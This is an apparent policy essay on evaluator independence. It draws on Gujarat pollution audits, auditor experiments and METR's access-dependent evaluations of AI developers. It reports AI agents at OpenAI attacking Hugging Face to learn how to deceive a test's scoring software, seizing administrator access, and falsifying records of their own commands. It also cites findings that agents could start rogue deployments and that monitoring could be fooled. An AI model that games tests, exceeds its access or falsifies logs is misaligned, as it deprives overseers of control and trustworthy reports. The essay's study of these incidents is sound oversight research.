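In research on company audits and credit ratings, a lenient report may reflect the kind of client that picked that auditor, because clients and auditors choose each other. Better statistics can only partly fix this problem. An experiment can avoid it by deciding at random which clients may choose their auditor. If researchers can also check the reports against the truth, they can measure leniency directly. J-PAL, a research centre that tests policies with randomised trials, observes in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that this is seldom possible. It was possible in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where private auditors measure pollution from factories.

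### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported the results to the factory and the regulator.

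The court's safeguards limited each team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear exposure.

Low prices suggested that some auditors were not even taking the samples. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, or about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

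The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
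- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each part corresponds to a term in the honest-reporting condition. Random assignment nearly eliminates *q* and *r*, because neither the audited factory nor any other can punish a strict auditor by hiring someone else. Re-measurement raises *p*, the chance of exposure. Accuracy pay works like a small *L*, since the least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate.

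### What auditors reported and what factories emitted

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-measurements put 59% above it. Day-to-day variation in pollution could explain a single mismatch, but not why so many of the auditors' readings, unlike the colleges', were just below the limit.

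| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row compares the auditors' and colleges' readings of the same pollutants. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the particle readings show that some auditors still tended to report numbers just under the limit.

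Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. A stricter comparison that also accounts for differences in actual pollution is less conclusive (*p* = 0.12).

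About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group influenced the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

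Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, probably because the regulator's penalties gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the regulator's responses when its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

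### Separating the parts of the reform

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or re-measurement. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays but factories still choose the auditor, factories can look for a lenient one. If nobody checks the readings, an assigned auditor can take bribes, and if the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to take the samples.

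Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, so there is some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

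Re-measurement may have improved audits even where factories still chose and paid their auditors. After the colleges began checking factories under this ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately on factories in the system if one of their clients had recently been checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If this finding is correct, a credible risk of exposure can improve audits even when clients pay for them.

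Higher pay alone probably does not explain the improvement, because audit firms working under both systems could have used the extra income on any of their audits but improved mainly those covered by the new rules. The effect of central payment alone is unknown. This is a problem for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool, since the reasoning behind the Gujarat experiment implies that a pool would achieve little if developers still chose their evaluators.

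In theory, an auditor with 15 equal clients should have enough reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is about 7%, even when a displeased client is certain to leave. Many Gujarat auditors still misreported in the ordinary audits, probably because the chance of exposure was close to zero. Duflo and colleagues add that an auditor could win work from other factories by becoming known as lenient. Frenkel expected that incentive to be strongest in markets with few clients, but it may also have operated among hundreds of factories. Having few clients makes dishonesty more tempting, but auditors with many clients can also be dishonest.

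The Norwegian auditors in Hope and Langli's study also had many clients, but showed no such leniency. Inspectors in Norway had a fair chance of finding a bad audit, whereas Gujarat's regulator hardly checked. The risk of being caught may therefore matter more than the risk of being sued, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

### Laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments can change who hires the auditor while keeping other rules the same. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire auditors and measured violations of independence directly. Violations were less common when investors had this power instead of managers. This supports the basic claim about client-paid audits, but investor selection would be hard to copy for AI because the people a model could harm have no way to choose an evaluator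 together.

Appointment by a third party avoids that difficulty. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, compared laboratory markets where managers hired the auditor with ones where an independent third party did. They also varied whether the instructions stated that auditors worked on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly when auditors no longer depended on managers and felt accountable to investors, even though the third party hired at random. It rose further when the third party considered auditors' past accuracy.

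The first improvement reflects changes in both who hires auditors and whom they feel they serve, so it does not measure the effect of random appointment alone. The second resembles the effect of accuracy pay in Gujarat, except that the reward is future work instead of a bonus. It suggests that random appointment gives up a useful incentive if the appointing body can judge accuracy.

*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a smaller experiment, which surveyed 81 auditors in eastern China. It compared auditors appointed by a regulator with those appointed by management, under higher and lower risk of litigation. Appointment by the regulator improved independence. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because each of the four groups had only about 20 auditors, and because auditors may be more willing to oppose a client in a survey than in a real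 dispute.

Laboratory studies and surveys also leave out much of what ties a real auditor to a client, such as years of working together or the hope of a job there. They are most useful as support for the findings of the Gujarat experiment, where auditors had real businesses to protect. The appointment experiments all find effects in the same direction, but none tests an auditor that depends on one of about five clients.

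### A simulation of an evaluator that sells to developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers competing for customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month, while one evaluator publishes scores for their models. The simulation also includes funders, a regulator and news media. Developers, funders and the regulator follow fixed rules in one version, while language models make their decisions in the other.

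Dave and colleagues studied what they call evaluator capture by letting the evaluator earn money from the developers it scores. A developer could pay to submit its model several times in a round and keep the best score. Developers that paid also learned much of how new tests would be scored. There is a real precedent for the repeated submissions. Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Keeping the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model never improves. The best of ten scores will on average exceed the model's true score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the measurement error.

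The main outcome was the concentration of the market for AI models, measured on an index from 0 to 1. In 30 runs with fixed rules, the paid arrangement raised concentration by an average of 0.041, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.20). In two runs with language models, concentration fell by 0.019 and 0.039. Both changes would go in the same direction half the time even if the arrangement had no effect. These changes are also small compared with ordinary variation: in the main part of the study, three runs with the same settings and language model ended with concentration between 0.29 and 0.53. Starting each pair of runs from the same random numbers reduces that variation, but the language models' answers still vary.

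In both language-model runs, the paid arrangement also slightly widened the gap between a model's score and how well it served its users. This is unsurprising, since the rules let developers buy extra attempts.

More runs would make these estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show that real markets work this way. Dave and colleagues set the value of early access high enough for its effect to stand out from the noise, and removed the usual delay before scores appear, which gave the mechanism its largest possible effect. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say they haven't established either change in concentration.

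The simulated evaluator also has no rivals and no reputation to lose, and it never has to choose between reporting honestly and keeping a client. The study therefore doesn't test DeAngelo's argument or Frenkel's. It suggests a separate hypothesis, that selling extra attempts or early information makes scores less useful to customers even if the evaluator reports every score accurately. Researchers could test this on real leaderboards.

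### From Gujarat to frontier AI

Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor under the reform had little reason to seek favor with any one of them. Thirty-four audit firms were active in the second year. If each were equally likely to be assigned, a factory would have about a 3% chance of getting the same one the next year. If a public body randomly assigned one of four evaluators to each of five AI developers, the chance would be 25%. An evaluator would expect to meet every developer again soon, and a developer could still reward a friendly evaluator with research access, free computing or jobs. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but in such a small market evaluators would keep much of their incentive to please them.

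Five developers are also too few for a similar experiment. Researchers could instead randomise individual evaluations, for example by choosing which ones a second team repeats. Frontier developers release several models a year and run many tests on each, so this could produce useful evidence within a few years. However, results from the same developer would not be independent.

The second advantage in Gujarat was that auditors were interchangeable. Certified teams used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a lottery was unlikely to send a factory an auditor who couldn't do the work. AI evaluators are more specialised, and a team that tests for biological risks might be a poor substitute for one that looks for deception. A lottery among teams with the right expertise would be fairer, but it might have only two or three entrants. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for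 more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit embedded evaluations, and they wouldn't necessarily restore the old incentive if the client has no say in the next assignment.

Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors in a concentrated market may have stronger reputations to protect, even when clients hire them. But they add that recent American history shows concentration is not enough to keep reports reliable. The Japanese and KPMG cases give further reason for doubt.

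Re-measurement is probably the hardest part of the reform to copy in AI audits. Proper sampling, including travel, would have added about 26,000 rupees ($520) per factory to an auditor's costs, and a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet within days. A second evaluator can likewise rerun an automated AI test and compare the scores, if the developer preserves the exact model and grants access again. METR's three-week search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system is much harder to repeat. A second team might find different weaknesses, which would not show that the first had been lenient.

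An alternative is to test the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor sometimes deliberately changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this could mean planting a known flaw in a copy of a model. The test would catch an evaluator that missed the flaw or kept quiet about it, but somebody other than the evaluator would need enough control over the model to plant it. Developers could also prepare for a test they expected. Factories in Gujarat, for example, knew the audit dates and could run their pollution controls on those days.

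Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish factories. It could close those that failed to submit an audit, and about 10% of the factories that submitted audits during the study had lost their water or electricity at least once in the previous year. Even so, around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the requirement applied to them, and the reform did not noticeably change this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the ordinary system, the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to submit audits. This problem would be worse in a voluntary system for AI, because the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse a randomly chosen evaluator.

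The reform also had unusual political support. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, points to a court that monitored pollution regulation, active citizens, and broad agreement among factories and auditors that the existing audits were not working. Frontier developers have publicly accepted the idea of outside evaluation but have not agreed to let someone else choose the evaluator. Accurate reports will also change developers' behaviour less if nobody acts on them, as happened with the factories only slightly over the limit.

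## Evidence that control of access can work like payment

A stock analyst who takes no money from the companies she writes about may still want their managers to answer her calls. If she expects them to stop answering after a harsh report, she has much the same reason to be lenient as if they paid her. Similarly, AI evaluators who refuse developers' money still need developers' permission to do their work.

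In the honest-reporting condition, equally valuable access from every developer has the same effect as equal fees. An unpaid evaluator with access to five developers and no liability therefore needs the same 25% chance of exposure as the paid auditor with five clients in the worked example. The required chance rises to 65% if an honest report may also drive other developers away.

Donors who would abandon a dishonest evaluator can lower these figures. Suppose donations are worth as much to the evaluator as access to two developers, and it would lose half of them if its dishonesty were exposed. The 25% then falls to 17%, and the 65% to 43%. But this assumes that donors would give the same amount whether or not developers gave the evaluator access. If they give partly because of its access, an evaluator that loses a developer will also lose some donations.

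### What METR declines and what it accepts

METR is the best-documented example of an evaluator that depends on access but not on fees. It refuses payment for both capability tests and reviews of developers' own risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page. It does accept access and free computing, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. A displeased developer could therefore withdraw the support METR uses for its other work, as well as the next evaluation.

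During the investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026, the investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing in six days. METR could probably have paid for this itself, since the amount is about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024 and less than 1% of the commitments it announced in August 2026.

OpenAI also provided access that money alone would not have bought. It raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small units of text) a minute, turned off filters that had been blocking their work on hacking, and gave them more than a thousand internal records.

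*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had piloted informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. METR thought evaluators should have formal agreements and commitments on access, but it did not yet have any. A binding commitment would prevent a developer from withdrawing access in response to one unfavorable report. In the inequality, this would reduce *q*, the chance that a true report loses the client.

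Access probably also helps METR raise money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters and covering March to June, begins with its "unprecedented access" to the models and internal information of four developers. Donors have good reason to value this access because it lets an evaluator find out more. But this means that METR's donations probably depend partly on its access, so they would not fully protect it if developers withdrew that access.

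### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR used that access for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without people's knowledge or permission. METR called this a rogue deployment. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and examined non-public information, including how the companies used those models themselves.

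METR negotiated the terms with the companies beforehand. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's announcements, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had the right to approve non-public evidence. A developer can make an evaluator's conclusion less convincing by withholding the evidence for it, even if it leaves the conclusion itself alone.

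METR still published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the four companies. It found that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, although the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its access let it report this without the caveats its previous projects had needed. Any pressure that came with the access has to be weighed against this gain, because an evaluator with only public information could not have reached so firm a conclusion.

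Covering four companies in one report may also have made it easier for METR to be frank. In its summary, METR wrote that the monitoring systems it studied varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled, but it didn't rank the companies. A developer has less reason to punish an evaluator for a criticism that applies equally to its competitors. The disadvantage is that customers and regulators can't tell which developer had the weakest monitoring.

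Some of METR's evidence also depended on what the companies chose to share. METR drew on incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A developer that expected harsh treatment could share fewer incidents next time while still giving METR all the access it had promised. METR and its readers might not notice, because nobody outside the company knows how many incidents there were.

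METR had accepted redactions before. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out: some details and wording of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said the omissions had not affected METR's conclusions. The list lets readers judge whether the missing material sounds important, but only METR and OpenAI know what it contained.

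### The scope of the investigation at OpenAI

The best evidence about how access affects an evaluator comes from the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the investigation's terms, the successive deliveries of data and the investigators' own doubts.

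The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that limited them to seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the investigators' data support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' scope.

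METR had published its own proposal for such investigations shortly before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, including the agents' "motives". Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

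The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it

It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, a shorter account, confirms that all other questions were out of scope. The excluded topics matter most to anyone deciding whether OpenAI can prevent another incident, so an evaluator can answer every agreed question honestly and still not tell those readers what they need to know.

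The scope's dates also excluded important events. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes a report in which OpenAI says agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI therefore did not use the scope to keep these events secret, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

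There is a reasonable case for a narrow scope. The investigators had agreed to only two days on site, and seven questions were already a lot for three people. METR's proposal also described an ideal investigation, and a real one would probably have fallen short of it even at a fully cooperative company. The published terms don't show how much of the narrowing came from lack of time and how much from OpenAI's preferences.

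### How two days became six

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit and later invited the investigators back twice. The table shows how much of the evidence they had on each visit. The transcripts record individual agents' actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated share of relevant activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 280 | No estimate yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
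| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

On the first visit, OpenAI initially gave the investigators a selected set of transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board that the agents had used. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

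On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need for a fuller picture. They offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble everything. This was a fairly safe concession by the investigators, because they kept the right to tell readers about the missing data.

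During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much activity was missing from their transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three. They reported in their next draft that their transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back.

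For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts selected by a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed. This time the investigators found exactly where an agent had written 93 of 100 sampled messages, and linked another six to agents in their data. Their method is a good model for other evaluations, because an evaluator that can't see everything may still be able to test whether its records are complete if it has a second set to compare them with.

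The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own commands. If the investigators had published after the second visit, they would have warned readers that their data were incomplete, but readers would not have known about the falsification.

The delays do not show that OpenAI was withholding evidence, because its own investigation was still under way and, Wijk and colleagues write, its understanding was changing alongside theirs. OpenAI raised the investigators' computing limits on both later visits, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. A company that wanted a superficial report could have stopped after two days, when it already had a draft. But the investigators could only ask for more data, and they needed a new invitation for each return visit.

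They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time available, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not test the internal model responsible for the other 95% or so, though OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

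### What OpenAI could remove or ask to change

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe in general the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from their report. It sent comments on the first draft on 2 August, then redactions and further comments on 12, 20 and 24 August. The report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

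OpenAI said it made most of the redactions to protect its intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, some details of how it had trained and used its internal model, and parts of the methods for one analysis.

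Most readers lose little when a redaction replaces a quotation with a paraphrase, although another researcher might have interpreted the original differently. Redacted details of training could help a competitor, but they could also help explain why the model behaved as it did. One person with knowledge of earlier dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that arguments arise because information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

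The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and had a procedure for cases where they could not agree. A statement at the top of the report tells readers whether, in the investigators' opinion, OpenAI had removed important information that the text could not describe. It says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly notes.

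This meant that even if OpenAI had insisted on removing something important, the investigators could have warned readers that it was missing. Evaluators don't always have that option. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract has only such a clause, readers might never learn that the evaluator had wanted to publish more.

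The statement still depends on what the investigators judge to be important. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to decide that a borderline redaction doesn't matter. The arrangement would be stronger if someone outside both organisations could read the full version and confirm that judgement.

OpenAI's influence also went beyond redactions. After its comments, the investigators corrected the report and edited it for "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". The people who ran OpenAI's systems were well placed to spot mistakes, but changes of emphasis are harder to judge. For example, moving a finding from the summary to page 60 would not make anything in the report false, but far fewer people would read that finding.

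### The investigators' account of their own incentives

Wijk and colleagues discuss this problem in a footnote. They explain that METR's work relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about incidents. They knew their report might lead developers not to invite outside researchers after future serious incidents. These considerations, they write, "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They say they still stand by their main claims and conclusions.

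This evidence is more direct than that from the studies of company audits and credit ratings, which had to infer pressure from patterns in published opinions. Here, the people who wrote the report say that concern about future access influenced how they wrote it, although OpenAI paid them nothing. This could have happened without any threat from OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described the general problem to Reuters, saying that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for access.

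We can't tell from the admission how large the effect was. "Judgment calls" could mean softening a few adjectives or deciding not to contest a redaction. The investigators give no examples, and readers can't identify the affected passages.

They worried that developers might stop inviting any outside researchers, which would leave the public knowing less about the next incident. This concern also differed from an auditor's fear of losing a fee, because the loss they counted in the inequality included losses to other evaluators and the public as well as their own.

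The evaluators may even have been right to make the trade, since the public could learn more overall if a slightly gentler report on this incident makes developers more open about the next five. But this argument can justify almost any concession, because the benefits lie in the future and nobody can check them. It would also justify the largest concessions to the most secretive developers, since they are the most likely to refuse access. Readers of a risk assessment usually want to know what the evaluator found, not a version adjusted for how the developer might react.

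### Evidence that the investigation stayed independent

The 91-page report was far from a favour to OpenAI. Platformer's journalist wrote that the attack now looked worse than he had understood. The investigators found that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to deceive the software that scored a test, not to steal the answers, as he and many others had thought. Someone mainly concerned to please OpenAI could have left out much of this, or expressed more doubt about it. The journalist discloses a conflict of interest of his own, as his fiancé works at Anthropic.

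Platformer also points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much. A company accepts real disadvantages when it invites investigators, gives them more data when they find gaps, and lets them publish damaging findings. The investigators thanked OpenAI's staff and praised the precedent the company had set. Their praise seems deserved, though an evaluator that hoped for another invitation would have reason to write the same thing.

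METR does not seem to have lost access because of the unfavourable report either. OpenAI, the developer concerned, later included METR in its embedded assessment programme. Anthropic also continued to work with METR, which published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Eight days later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate. The continued work with both developers suggests that *q* and *r* may be lower for METR than the worked example assumes.

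Developers may tolerate honest criticism from METR because its name makes their own claims more credible, as DeAngelo's argument would predict. Or METR may have kept its access because it was careful about how it criticised them. The severity of what the investigators published supports the first explanation, their footnote gives some support to the second, and both could easily be true.

OpenAI also had more reason than usual to cooperate. The attack had a victim outside the company and was already public when the investigators arrived, so OpenAI needed an account that people would believe. A developer that discovers an incident nobody else knows about doesn't need one, and can investigate privately or invite an evaluator on stricter terms. The investigation is therefore a poor guide to how much access evaluators would get in less visible cases.

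### Measuring the effect of access

One investigation can show that an unpaid evaluator may still feel pressure because it needs access. It can't show how often that pressure changes a report, because nobody knows what the same three people would have written if they had a legal right to the evidence. They are also probably not typical, since they told readers about the pressure, and an evaluator that had made larger concessions might well have kept quiet about them.

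The drafts could provide a better measure. The investigators sent OpenAI at least five versions between 1 and 21 August, and a reviewer bound by confidentiality could compare them with the published report. New data arrived between some versions, so the reviewer would have to distinguish changes prompted by new evidence from those prompted by OpenAI's comments. Factual corrections would not be a concern. But if the investigators had repeatedly moved findings they still believed out of the summary or worded them more vaguely, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's control of access had softened the report.

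## The embedded evaluation agreements of autumn 2026

The terms of the Hugging Face investigation covered one incident, but in the autumn of 2026 developers and evaluators had to settle the same questions about scope, data and redactions for embedded evaluation teams that would stay for months. Developers began by making public promises, evaluators published the conditions they wanted, and the two sides reached agreements between September and November. The gap between what evaluators asked for and what they got roughly indicates how much power each side had.

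### The September promises and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access the same day. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as saying days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also wanted evaluators and developers to agree on scope and access before testing, and developers to be able to protect sensitive information. Under those conditions, an evaluator could have full control over its report but no permission to examine the most worrying part of the company.

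Evaluators and researchers published their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it by then, and over 200 by October. They asked for the following:

- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. The developer may still protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.
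- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.
- The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, and the two should have no other significant commercial business.
- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. The developer may redact information only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
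- Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after an unflattering report.

The signatories include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, who signed in a personal capacity but whose organisations could benefit from better terms. Many others, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have no evaluation business.

The condition on payment would still allow a developer to choose an evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and then decide whether to hire it again, as in company audits. The demand for secure funding would better protect an evaluator that reports bad news, but the letter does not specifically mention the loss of future access, which would probably hurt an evaluator like METR more than the loss of any fee.

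The signatories cite the forum's AEF-1 standard as one example of putting such conditions into standard terms. They point to early use by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, but add that far more work is necessary. AEF-1 helps readers see the conditions under which an evaluator worked, but it can't force a developer to offer better ones, because a developer that dislikes the standard can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

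### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, which the letter would allow. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the letter also opposes other significant business between an evaluator and the developer it evaluates, and Accenture and Anthropic already did a good deal of business together.

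Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group the previous December. Accenture was to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's coding tool. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a centre inside Accenture, funded by both, to design more of them.

The evaluation fees are likely to be tiny by Accenture's standards. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, and Anthropic may well spend much of the money on other things. By this measure, Accenture depends on Anthropic about as little as the biggest accounting firms depend on their largest clients. The fees could still matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the work.

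The 0.3% leaves out income from the joint business group, because companies that hire Accenture to install and adapt Claude pay Accenture, not Anthropic. If each of the 30,000 trained staff brought in $20,000 a year of work that Accenture would lose without Claude, that work would be worth $600 million, three times the assumed fee. The $20,000 figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a client can influence more of an evaluator's income than the small amount it pays directly.

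Some of that income would be at risk even if Anthropic never retaliated. If Faculty reported that Claude behaved unpredictably in a bank's systems, other banks might stop buying the services Accenture had built around Claude. The honest-reporting condition used earlier omits this loss because it counts only what the auditor loses when clients leave. Including the loss would make the condition harder to meet.

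Anthropic would also lose if the two companies fell out. Amodei described the rollout of the coding tool at Accenture as Anthropic's largest deployment so far, and Accenture's consultants can sell Claude to companies that Anthropic might not reach on its own. Accenture therefore has much more bargaining power than a small nonprofit. But it has little commercial reason to use that power to publish harsher reports, because both companies earn more when customers trust Claude.

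One argument for Accenture as an evaluator is that it has good reason to look for faults, since a failure at a client to which it had recommended Claude could embarrass it. But it can warn Anthropic about those faults privately, without telling the public. The agreement also lets Accenture work for other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. If several of them hire Faculty, its evaluation work will depend less on Anthropic, though the business group will still depend on Claude.

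Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily meets this standard if dependence means being unable to survive without Anthropic, but it is much less clear that it does if dependence means having a lot to lose.

### How control over publication changed

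The written terms of METR's evaluations became more favourable to METR during 2026. In June, METR (2026) noted at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. For its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text but that METR approved the final version. In October, METR gained the right to publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto publication.

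The October change followed difficult talks. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, less than a month after the September promises, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one person. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

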